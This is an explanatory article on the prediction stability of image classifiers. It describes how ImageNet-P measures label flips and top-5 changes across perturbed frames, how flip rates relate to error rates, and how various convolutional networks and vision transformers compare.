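# Prediction stability in image classifiers: flip rates under small perturbations, one-pixel shifts and adjacent video frames

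## What prediction stability is and how it differs from accuracy

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "beagle", "toaster" or "school bus". The class with the highest score is its top-1 prediction. Researchers commonly train and test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They report accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the top-1 prediction matches the label. Prediction stability is instead about whether the top-1 prediction stays the same across two versions of a picture that look alike to a person, such as neighbouring frames of a video. If the prediction changes, the change is called a flip.

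Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, producing grids of numbers called feature maps. Later layers filter those maps in the same way, and the last layer turns the result into class scores. Stride is the distance a filter moves between readings. With a stride of two, a layer keeps only every second value in each direction, so its map has a quarter as many entries and later layers have less to compute. A vision transformer cuts the picture into a grid of square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then mix information between the patches before a final layer scores the classes.

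Convolutional networks were meant to be stable under shifts. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, describe two intended properties. A layer is shift-equivariant if its output moves along with the picture, and a classifier is shift-invariant if its output does not change when the picture moves. Equivariant layers can give an invariant classifier if the last stage uses only the average of each feature map, because moving a map does not change its average. Stride breaks equivariance, because a one-pixel shift of the picture would have to move a stride-two map by half an entry.

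Flips cause their own problems in practice, such as flicker when a program labels each video frame separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, changed the scale of pictures in small steps and found that ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, changed its label between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time. At 30 frames a second, that rate would mean four or five label changes a second. Saving a picture can also cause flips. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, re-encoded 32-pixel-wide pictures as JPEGs of quality 75, and four convolutional networks flipped on an average of 21.7% of them.

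Erratic predictions also undermine users' trust, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, and can mislead methods that explain a decision by altering the image step by step and tracking how the prediction changes. As an example of a security risk, Michaeli and colleagues describe a person who keeps moving in front of a face scanner until it reports a match.

### Three definitions of robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich compare three properties. Here f is the classifier, x is a picture, y is its true label and P is the probability over test pictures.

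- **Corruption robustness** is the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over corruptions c, which are degradations such as noise, blur or snow.
- **Perturbation robustness** is the average of P(f(ε(x)) = f(x)) over small, general changes ε, such as a slight rotation.
- **Adversarial robustness** is the lowest value of P(f(x + δ) = y) over small changes δ, which an attacker fits to the particular classifier.

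Unlike accuracy, perturbation robustness does not depend on the true label. It measures whether the classifier gives the same answer on an altered picture as on the original, even if that answer is wrong, so it needs no labelled pictures. It is also an average and does not require a search for a damaging change. For example, the 2018 study *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* applied one fixed one-pixel change to every picture and still fooled the networks about 30% of the time.

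Whether a measure uses true labels is a separate choice from whether it averages over shifts or takes the worst case, and papers combine the two choices differently. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) measures shift consistency, which is how often a classifier gives the same top-1 prediction for two randomly shifted versions of a picture. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) also use a stricter measure, which counts a picture as stable only if no shift in an allowed set changes the prediction. They call this adversarial robustness, although it doesn't use true labels. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) use labels to measure worst-case shift accuracy, counting the pictures that a network classifies correctly at every allowed shift.

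### Circular shifts and crop shifts

The word "shift" covers two operations. In one example, a row of six pixels has brightness 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a classifier receives only five of them at a time. The content then moves one pixel to the left.

| Version | The five pixels the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| After a circular shift | 20, 30, 40, 50, 10 |
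| After a crop shift | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |

In a circular shift, the pixel that leaves on the left re-enters on the right. In a crop shift, the window moves over a larger picture, so one pixel disappears and a new one comes in. A camera that turns slightly produces something close to a crop shift, which is why Shifman and Weiss call such shifts realistic. They followed the usual ImageNet routine of resizing the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cutting out a 224 by 224 window, then moved the window. They kept only pictures in which the labelled object stays fully visible in every window, because a change of answer might be justified if part of the object were cut off.

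Circular shifts are easier to reason about because no information enters or leaves the image. The five values above average 30 before and after the circular shift, but the crop shift raises the average to 40. A proof that a network's predictions never flip under circular shifts therefore does not cover crop shifts. Michaeli and colleagues note that real cameras rarely move the scene by a whole number of pixels, so a proof for whole-pixel shifts does not cover them either.

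### How flips relate to errors

The top-1 prediction depends only on which score is highest. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) observes that an arbitrarily small change in the scores can therefore flip the prediction from "beagle" to "basset" if the two scores are close enough. Kalita and Singh give an exact condition. A flip is possible only if the margin, which is the gap between the two highest raw scores, is at most √2 times the length of the vector of changes in all the scores. The factor is √2 because a change of a given length narrows the gap most when the highest score falls and the second-highest rises by the same amount.

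A flip can change a right prediction to a wrong one, a wrong prediction to the right one, or one wrong prediction to another. Flip probability, the share of compared pairs on which the top-1 prediction differs, counts all three equally, so correcting an error raises it as much as making one. These three categories assume that each picture has one true label. Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, give the example of a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog. If its label is "cat", a change from "cat" to "dog" counts as right to wrong, though either answer describes the picture.

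When predictions change, accuracy changes only by the number of corrections minus the number of new mistakes. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, asked a model that combines vision and language 64 yes/no questions about pictures, then repeated them with the order of its internal image features shuffled. Accuracy was 78.1% both times, although two answers had changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. ImageNet has 999 wrong answers for every picture, so a prediction can also flip from one wrong answer to another, which is impossible with yes/no questions and doesn't affect accuracy.

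How far, then, does accuracy limit flips? Suppose that the true label is the same on both frames. This is reasonable for mild changes: when Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model judge 360 altered pictures without showing it the labels, it put every one in its original class. Let a be the share of pictures that go from right to wrong, b the share that go from wrong to right, d the share that go from one wrong answer to another, and s the share that keep the same wrong answer. The error rates e and e' on the two frames and the flip probability F are then

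- e = b + d + s
- e' = a + d + s
- F = a + b + d

Subtracting the error rates gives e' − e = a − b. The size of that difference cannot exceed a + b, and so cannot exceed F. Adding the error rates gives e + e' = F + d + 2s, which is at least F. Hence

|e − e'| ≤ F ≤ e + e'.

The upper limit reflects a simple fact: two different answers cannot both be right, so every flip uses up at least one error.

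Hendrycks and Dietterich report that ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, has an error rate of 23.9% on undamaged ImageNet pictures. If the error rate is 23.9% on both frames, the flip probability can be anything from 0 to 47.8%. It is zero if the network misclassifies the same pictures in both frames and gives the same wrong answers. It reaches 47.8% if the network misclassifies no picture in both frames, so that 23.9% of pictures go from right to wrong and another 23.9% from wrong to right. It can also be 23.9% without any picture changing between right and wrong, if every misclassified picture gets a different wrong answer in the second frame. Accuracy tightly limits the flip probability only when errors are rare. With 1% error on both frames, for example, at most 2% of pictures can flip.

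The same arithmetic applies to any two sets of answers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare two models on one set of examples. If one model is 90% accurate and its replacement 91%, their answers differ on at least 1% of the examples and at most 19%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) extends the upper limit to K versions of each question. The share of questions whose answer changes between any of the versions is at most K times the average error rate. At ResNet-50's error rate, the limit exceeds 100% once there are five versions, so it no longer restricts how many answers can change.

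Perfect stability is easy to achieve but useless on its own. A classifier that answers "beagle" to every picture never flips, but with 1,000 equally common classes it is right once in a thousand. Turnbull and Čevora argue that only such constant classifiers are stable everywhere, because any two possible answers must have a boundary between them, and pictures close enough to it flip under the slightest change. A classifier that varies its answers can still be stable against a limited set of changes, but it can achieve this by ignoring useful information. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves that if a linear classifier, which scores a picture by a weighted sum of its pixels, must give the same answer at every circular shift, it can use only the average pixel value, so it can only tell bright pictures from dark ones.

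### Accuracy and stability in measured models

Among trained networks, accuracy and stability mostly rise together. In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) tested 150 ImageNet models on images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and on greyscale copies. Each pair of original and altered images scored zero if the model's answer changed, and otherwise scored the geometric mean of its two confidence values. The correlation of this score with accuracy was above 0.91 for rotation and above 0.84 for greyscale. This is weak evidence about flip rates under small perturbations, because the rotations are large changes and the score mixes confidence with agreement. A study by Ok and colleagues counted only changed answers, but in language models that took multiple-choice tests with the options in different orders. Across 41 models and 12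 tests, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95.

The margin probably explains much of this. Kalita and Singh found that, among images with equal margins, mild changes moved the scores of correctly and incorrectly classified images by similar amounts. Whether an image's prediction flipped depended mostly on its starting margin, and classifiers also make most of their mistakes on images with narrow margins. A network that gains accuracy by separating its classes more widely should therefore also flip less often.

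But a design change can make a model much more stable with almost no change in accuracy. Michaeli and Soudry compared XCiT-Nano, a small vision transformer, with a version whose layers they had rebuilt to handle shifts properly. The rebuilt version kept its answer after a random circular shift on 99.2% of pictures, up from 83.7% for the original, while accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 70.5%.

Classifiers can also have similar stability but very different accuracy. Kalita and Singh fitted one ResNet-50 with a new final layer for each of several tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, it was 88.3% accurate and kept 92.9% of its answers under six mild changes. On retinal scans it was only 62.3% accurate but kept 93.2%, or about 92% without the two-degree rotation, which had no effect on the scans. Accuracy on the scans was low partly because some conditions were much rarer in the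 training data than in the test data. A ResNet-18 trained in the same way recognised only 12% of the scans that showed drusen, deposits beneath the retina, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers.

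## How ImageNet-P measures flips and top-5 changes

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-P so that researchers could compare networks' stability fairly, using the same pictures, the same changes and the same score. They released it alongside ImageNet-C, a set of visibly corrupted pictures for testing accuracy. ImageNet-P consists of short synthetic sequences. Each starts from one of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set and has more than 30 frames, with only a slight change from one frame to the next.

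### Building the sequences

Every picture yields ten sequences, one for each type of perturbation. Two types add noise. Gaussian noise can appear in photographs taken in low light, and shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light. The other types are motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. Tilt imitates a small change of viewpoint by rotating the picture slightly in three dimensions. Hendrycks and Dietterich stopped at ten types to limit the dataset's size and the testing time. Even so, ImageNet-P has more than 15 million frames, while ImageNet-C has 3.75 million pictures.

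In eight of the ten types, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the frame before it, so the change builds up. In a translation sequence, the picture slides from right to left, one pixel per frame. In a brightness sequence, it grows steadily brighter. The steps are small enough that even the last frame is still a clear picture. In the two noise types, the first frame is the clean picture and every later frame is the same picture with fresh noise, so the noise does not build up.

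Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the sequences as MP4 video files. Video compression usually discards some detail, so a decoded frame may differ slightly from what the perturbation alone would produce. But everyone who uses the files gets the same frames, which keeps comparisons between networks fair. Smaller editions include CIFAR-10-P and Tiny ImageNet-P, which has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide.

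The benchmark's rules are meant to keep the perturbations new to the network. Researchers may train on ImageNet and other data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ten perturbations and ask anyone who does so to report it. For tuning, they supply sequences with other changes, such as spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens. They allow random cropping, although it overlaps with translation. Because cropping is a standard part of training, most networks have been trained on shifted images before the test.

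### Flip probability and flip rate

Take m sequences of one perturbation type p, each with n frames, and write x(i, j) for frame j of sequence i. The flip probability of a classifier f is the share of neighbouring frames on which its top-1 predictions differ:

FP(f, p) = 1/(m(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, j − 1))]

Here i runs from 1 to m and j from 2 to n. The bracketed term equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. The divisor is m(n − 1) because n frames form n − 1 neighbouring pairs.

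For the two noise types, Hendrycks and Dietterich replace x(i, j − 1) with x(i, 1), so that they compare each noisy frame with the clean picture. Two neighbouring noisy frames are just separate samples of noise, with no gradual change between them. The choice of comparison frame matters a good deal, as three invented lists of predictions on six frames show:

| Predictions on six frames | Flips against the previous frame | Flips against the first frame |
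|---|---|---|
| beagle, basset, basset, basset, basset, basset | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| beagle, basset, beagle, basset, beagle, basset | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| beagle, beagle, beagle, beagle, beagle, basset | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

If a prediction changes and stays changed, this counts as one flip in a brightness sequence, but in a noise sequence it counts again at every later frame. For the eight gradual types, the flip probability therefore mostly reflects repeated changes in the prediction. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) describes each sequence as a video and refers to the "jaggedness" of the network's predictions.

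Some perturbations cause far more flips than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and then average the ratios over the ten types:

- flip rate: FR(f, p) = FP(f, p) / FP(AlexNet, p)
- mean flip rate: mFR(f) = (1/10) × Σₚ FR(f, p)

Both are usually given as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 on every type. A lower score means fewer flips.

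Under translation, AlexNet changes its top-1 prediction on 11.01% of the one-pixel steps. ResNet-50 has a flip rate of 44, so it flips on 0.44 × 11.01%, or about 4.8%, of the steps. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 steps, so the expected number of flips per sequence is about 1.5 for ResNet-50 (30 × 0.048) and 3.3 for AlexNet.

The average flip probability doesn't determine how many sequences contain a flip, so researchers have to count those sequences directly. Three different patterns could all give an average of 4.8%. If every step independently had a 4.8% chance of a flip, about 23% of sequences would have none. If 4.8% of the pictures flipped at every step and the rest never did, about 95% would have none. If every sequence had one or two flips, no sequence would be free of them. Flips are probably clustered a good deal in certain pictures, since pictures with narrow margins flip more easily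 than others.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also offer a harder variant, with code in their repository, that compares each frame with the one two frames ahead, so a translation comparison covers two pixels. For noise, where distance along the sequence means nothing, they supply sequences with stronger noise. If the predictions for frames two apart differ, the prediction must have flipped on at least one of the two steps between them, so the new flip probability can be at most roughly twice the old one. It can also be lower. If a network alternates between "beagle" and "basset" from frame to frame, its flip probability under the variant is zero, because every second frame gets the same answer.

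### Top-5 distance

A program that shows its user the five likeliest classes can look erratic even if the first entry never changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore score changes in the whole top-five list. Suppose that a class holds position i in the ranking for one frame and position σ(i) in the ranking for the other. The distance between the two rankings is

d = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[1 ≤ j − 1 ≤ 5]

where i runs from 1 to 5 and j runs from min(i, σ(i)) + 1 to max(i, σ(i)). The inner sum counts how many places a class has moved, but it stops counting once the class has left the top five. The same formula can be written more simply:

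d = Σᵢ |i − min(σ(i), 6)|

Any class that drops out of the top five is treated as if it were sixth. Three cases show how this works:

- **The first two classes swap places.** The new positions of the original top five are 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The distance is |1 − 2| + |2 − 1| + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2.
- **The fifth and sixth classes swap places.** The new positions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the distance is |5 − 6| = 1. The class that rises from sixth to fifth adds nothing, because the sum covers only the five classes that began in the list.
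- **The top five reverse their order.** The new positions are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The distance is 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 12.

A fall from fifth place to seventh also scores 1, as would a fall from fifth to 700th, because a user who sees only the top five classes cannot tell these falls apart. If five new classes replace the whole list, the distance is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15.

Because the sum covers only five classes, the distance can depend on which frame comes first. If the top class drops to sixth and the next five each move up one place, the distance is 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. In the opposite direction, the sixth class moves to the top and pushes each of the original five down one place, so the distance is 5.

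The score for a perturbation type is the expected distance over all the compared pairs:

uT5D(f, p) = E[d(x(i, j), x(i, j − 1))]

For noise, each frame is again compared with the first frame, x(i, 1), instead of the previous one, x(i, j − 1). Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula for gradual changes as a probability, but it has to be an expectation because a distance can exceed 1. The "u" in uT5D stands for "unstandardized". Dividing uT5D by AlexNet's value gives the top-5 distance, T5D, and averaging T5D over the ten perturbation types gives mT5D.

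On translation sequences, AlexNet's expected distance is 2.63 per step, and ResNet-50's is 64% of that, or about 1.7. This is slightly less than the distance produced by swapping the top two classes at every one-pixel step. But ResNet-50 changes its top-1 prediction on only about one step in twenty, so most of the reordering must happen below first place.

The top-5 distance weights every position in the list equally, so swapping the first two classes scores the same as swapping the fourth and fifth. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention an alternative that covers all 1,000 classes and gives the class in position i a weight of 1/i. Under that formula, swapping the first two classes scores 0.75 and swapping the fifth and sixth scores about 0.012, a ratio of about 60. Under the top-5 distance, the ratio between the same two swaps is 2.

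### What the scores leave out

Hendrycks and Dietterich left class probabilities out of both scores because networks differ in calibration, which is how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose that only two classes matter and the gap between their raw scores shrinks from 2 to 1. With the usual softmax conversion, the probability of the leading class falls from 88% to 73%. In a second network with raw scores half as large, it falls only from 73% to 62%. The two networks rank the classes identically on every picture, yet a stability score based on probabilities would rate the second one as steadier.

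A drawback of counting flips is that it ignores how much the confidence changed. A tiny change that swaps two nearly tied top classes counts as a full flip, while a fall from 99% to 51% for "beagle" doesn't count because "beagle" is still the top class. The top-5 distance also ignores confidence, because it uses only the order of the classes.

ImageNet-P also has no counterpart to the relative score of ImageNet-C. The main ImageNet-C score, mCE, is a network's error on corrupted pictures divided by AlexNet's and averaged over the types of corruption. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, to show how much the corruption raises the error. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that they found no natural way to do the same for mFR. A clean picture compared with itself never flips, so there is no obvious quantity to subtract. mFR alone therefore cannot show whether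 a network is steady because it makes few errors or for some other reason. Testing whether stability is a property in its own right requires comparing mFR with accuracy across many networks.

Flips between two wrong answers also count in full, which is reasonable where the concern is flicker. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean ImageNet pictures, so many such flips are possible, and they raise the AlexNet values by which every other network's score is divided. A low flip rate may therefore partly reflect AlexNet's flips between wrong answers, but the published averages do not show how much.

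### What dividing by AlexNet does to the average

Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's raw values, which make it possible to turn a published flip rate back into a share of comparisons:

| Perturbation | AlexNet's flip probability | AlexNet's expected top-5 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65% | 4.77 |
| Shot noise | 30.06% | 5.76 |
| Motion blur | 9.30% | 1.93 |
| Zoom blur | 5.94% | 1.34 |
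| Snow | 11.93% | 2.42 |
| Brightness | 4.89% | 1.19 |
| Translate | 11.01% | 2.63 |
| Rotate | 13.10% | 2.95 |
| Tilt | 7.05% | 1.75 |
| Scale | 23.53% | 4.48 |

Dividing by AlexNet's flip rate gives all ten perturbation types equal weight. Otherwise shot noise, Gaussian noise and scale would dominate the average, since they account for more than half of the total in the middle column. Halving AlexNet's flips on any one type lowers mFR by five points, which takes about 2.4 fewer flips per hundred comparisons for brightness and about 15 fewer for shot noise.

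Because mFR gives each perturbation type's ratio equal weight, a flip counts for more in types where AlexNet rarely flips. Lowering the flip probability by one percentage point reduces mFR by 2.0 points for brightness but only 0.33 points for shot noise. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two networks each match AlexNet on all but one type. The first flips on 2.89% of brightness comparisons instead of 4.89%, and the second on 20.06% of shot-noise comparisons instead of 30.06%. The first has the better mFR, 95.9 against 96.7, although the second avoids five times as many flips.

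Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Raw flip probabilities partly reflect the step size Hendrycks and Dietterich chose for each type, and the noise types also use a different comparison frame. Neither justifies counting shot noise six times as much as brightness. But AlexNet's weaknesses are not a natural measure of importance either, and another baseline would give different weights. For predicting flicker in a particular application, the raw values for the changes that occur there are more useful.

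Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, defines mFR as an average of ratios, mFR = ⟨FP / FP of AlexNet⟩. Taking the ratio of the averages gives a different number. ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0. Multiplying its ten flip rates by AlexNet's raw values gives an average flip probability of about 7.9%, which is 56% of AlexNet's 14.0%.

### Different scores under the name mFR

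So an mFR of 58 does not mean that the prediction changes on 58% of frames. Some papers word their results in a way that makes this easy to misread. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues write that AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered pictures, "decreases perturbation instability from 57.2% to 37.4%". Those percentages are relative to AlexNet. On average, the prediction changed in about 7.8% of comparisons without AugMix and 5.3% with it.

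"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" calls the raw average mean flip probability (mFP) and the normalised average mean flip rate (mFR). However, its appendix labels the same CIFAR-10-P results mFR in the text and mean flip probability in the caption. These values, which range from 1.5% to 6.3%, are raw averages.

Other papers use the name mFR for raw percentages throughout. Sandru, Georgescu and Ionescu (2022), in *Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations*, report an "mFR" of 12.94% for a ResNet-18 under translation. This is the share of consecutive pictures on which the label changed. If it were a ratio, the network would be almost eight times as stable as AlexNet. Sandru and colleagues made their own test sequences for this result from Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 pixels wide instead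 of the usual 224. A one-pixel step is a larger part of these smaller pictures, so AlexNet's 11.01% is not a fair comparison. They also subtract the average of their flip percentages from accuracy to get a single trade-off score, which would make little sense with ratios to AlexNet.

Papers also vary the baseline and the test. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) computes mFR only for shifts. On ImageNet, it uses shifts of one to eight pixels and divides by AlexNet's score. On CIFAR-10, it uses shifts of one to four pixels and divides by ResNet-18's score. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) defines mFR with an unspecified baseline instead of AlexNet, and its formula compares every frame with the previous one, even for noise. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of network designs and training methods,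 reports the negative of the mean flip probability, so that a higher score is better.

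## Whether models that resist corruption also flip less on ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the same seven convolutional networks, all trained only on clean ImageNet images, on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. SqueezeNet is a very small network about as accurate as AlexNet. VGG-11 and VGG-19 are plain stacks of 11 and 19 layers, while the ResNets add shortcuts that carry information past some layers. One version of VGG-19 uses batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a standard scale. Lower is better in every column, and the number in brackets is the network's rank.

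| Network | Clean error | mCE | mFR | mT5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% (7) | 100.0 (6) | 100.0 (6) | 100.0 (6) |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% (6) | 104.4 (7) | 112.6 (7) | 112.9 (7) |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% (5) | 93.5 (5) | 74.9 (5) | 83.9 (4) |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% (3) | 88.9 (4) | 66.9 (3) | 78.6 (2) |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% (2) | 81.6 (2) | 65.1 (2) | 80.5 (3) |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% (4) | 84.7 (3) | 72.8 (4) | 87.0 (5) |
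| ResNet-50 | 23.9% (1) | 76.7 (1) | 58.0 (1) | 78.3 (1) |

Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption and perturbation robustness "track distinct concepts". They write that VGG networks handle corrupted images worse than ResNets but can be at least as stable under small perturbations, and that batch normalisation made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. They do not infer a trade-off, because other networks improved on both.

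### Rank correlations among the seven networks

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two scores put the networks in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For n networks whose two ranks differ by d places,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Ranking the networks by mFR instead of mCE only swaps ResNet-18 and VGG-19, in third and fourth place, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/336 = 0.96. Ranking them by mT5D instead of mCE moves two networks by one place and two others by two places, so Σd² = 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/336 = 0.82.

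AlexNet and SqueezeNet raise both figures because they rank last or second to last on every measure. Without them, mCE has a correlation of 0.90 with mFR and 0.50 with mT5D. Five networks are too few to say much, but the claim that corruption robustness and perturbation robustness are distinct concepts clearly has more support from mT5D, the top-5 measure, than from flips. Hendrycks and Dietterich make that claim in the caption to a chart of mT5D.

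Whether batch normalisation makes VGG-19 more stable depends on the metric. It worsened mT5D from 78.6 to 80.5 but improved mFR from 66.9 to 65.1, with the average flip probability falling from about 9.3% to 8.8%. Likewise, VGG-11 beats ResNet-18 on mT5D but not on mFR. VGG-19 beats ResNet-18 on both and is more accurate on clean images, but it has a worse mCE, so in this pair stability follows clean accuracy rather than corruption robustness.

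The averages also hide a pattern in the flip rates for single perturbations, given here as percentages of AlexNet's:

| Perturbation | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | VGG-19 with batch normalisation | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 89 | 74 | 75 | 67 | 59 |
| Shot noise | 90 | 73 | 76 | 66 | 58 |
| Motion blur | 85 | 75 | 82 | 75 | 64 |
| Zoom blur | 84 | 85 | 84 | 86 | 72 |
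| Snow | 80 | 75 | 73 | 70 | 63 |
| Brightness | 76 | 78 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Translate | 52 | 63 | 41 | 45 | 44 |
| Rotate | 64 | 66 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| Tilt | 69 | 73 | 60 | 56 | 57 |
| Scale | 59 | 66 | 49 | 51 | 48 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same clean error, but VGG-11 flips much more under noise and less under translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. VGG-19 flips slightly less than ResNet-50 under translation, although ResNet-50 is more accurate. Batch normalisation reduced VGG-19's flips under noise but increased them under translation, rotation and scaling.

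ResNet-18 does better than VGG-11 under noise on both benchmarks. With Gaussian and shot noise, VGG-11's error is 97% of AlexNet's, compared with 87% and 88% for ResNet-18, and VGG-11's predictions also flip more often under noise on ImageNet-P. But ImageNet-C contains no translation, rotation, tilt or scaling, the changes under which VGG networks do best. The VGG example may therefore reflect the difference between noise and movement more than the difference between correct and consistent answers.

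### Larger networks and multiscale networks

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested DenseNets, in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, and ResNeXts, which split the work of a layer among parallel branches. All three scores put these networks in the same order:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | mFR | mT5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 58.0 | 78.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 56.4 | 76.8 |
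| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 52.4 | 74.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 43.2 | 65.9 |

Clean error does not fully explain that order. DenseNet-121 makes more errors on clean images than ResNet-50 but does better on the other three scores. ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 have equal clean error, yet DenseNet-161 does better on corruptions and, by a wider margin, on flips.

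Multiscale networks are an exception. An ordinary convolutional network processes fine detail first and builds an overall view layer by layer. A multiscale network processes fine and coarse versions of the image side by side in each layer, which may help it suppress pixel noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two such designs, Multigrid networks and MSDNets. Both had a clean error of 24.6%, slightly worse than ResNet-50's, but their mean corruption errors (mCE) were lower, at 73.3 and 73.6 against ResNet-50's 76.7. Neither gave "any noticeable benefit in perturbation robustness".

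That finding fits the idea that corruption robustness and perturbation stability are separate properties, but it is weak evidence for it. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the result in words and give no mFR for either multiscale design. DenseNet-121 has almost the same mCE as the multiscale networks, 73.4, and its mFR is only 1.6 points below ResNet-50's. So even if the multiscale networks had followed the general pattern, their expected gain in stability would have been small enough to overlook.

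### Very large training sets

In 2019, two groups of models trained on hundreds of millions of extra pictures lowered both scores sharply. Orhan tested ResNeXt models that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram pictures with noisy labels (weak supervision) and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. One has the same design as a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the data. The others are wider.

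In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used 300 million unlabeled images. They trained a "teacher" network on ImageNet and had it label the extra images. They then trained a "student" of equal or larger size on both sets, while distorting its input images and randomly switching off parts of the network. The student then became the next teacher, and they repeated the process three times. Their final network was EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network.

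| Model | Extra pictures | ImageNet accuracy | mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, width 8 | none | 79.3% | 66.6 | 46.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, width 8 | Instagram | 82.2% | 51.7 | 38.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, width 16 | Instagram | 84.2% | 48.8 | 32.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, width 32 | Instagram | 85.1% | 47.0 | 29.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, width 48 | Instagram | 85.4% | 45.7 | 27.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | none | 85.5% | 47.5 | 27.2 |
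| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 300 million unlabelled | 88.4% | 30.0 | 14.2 |

The EfficientNet scores are for test images 224 pixels wide. With 299-pixel images, Noisy Student reached an mCE of 28.3 and an mFR of 12.2. The accuracies are for versions that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned at a higher resolution and did not use in the robustness tests.

Data and size had different effects on the ResNeXts. Adding the Instagram pictures without changing the design cut mCE by 22% and mFR by 16%. Increasing the network's width from 8 to 48 then cut mCE by a further 12% and mFR by a further 28%. EfficientNet-L2 without extra pictures roughly matches the widest Instagram model on accuracy, mCE and mFR, so extra data is not the only way to reach these scores.

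Noisy Student nearly halved EfficientNet-L2's flips, although its error rate on the ImageNet-P frames fell by only about a quarter, from 19.6% to 14.8%. The student has to give a distorted picture the label that the teacher gave the clean one, which trains it directly for consistency. This may matter more than the number of training pictures. Xie and colleagues write that the method enforces consistent predictions across altered versions of a picture, although they say they did not deliberately optimise it for robustness.

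An mFR of 14.2 corresponds to a flip on roughly 2% of comparisons. This is far below the 14.8% error rate, so most of the network's wrong answers must persist from frame to frame. In the relation from the first section, e + e' = F + d + 2s, setting e and e' to 14.8% and F to 2%, with d no larger than F, gives s of at least 12.8%, which means at least about six in seven wrong answers stay the same.

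### Transformers and the newest scores

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared a large vision transformer, ViT L-16, with BiT-m r101x3, an enlarged ResNet. Google had first trained both on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The transformer and BiT had similar accuracy on clean pictures (85.2% and 84.7%), but the transformer did much better on both corruptions (mCE of 45.5 against 58.3) and flips (mFR of 33.1 against 50.0). Details of their training also differed, so the design alone may not explain the gap.

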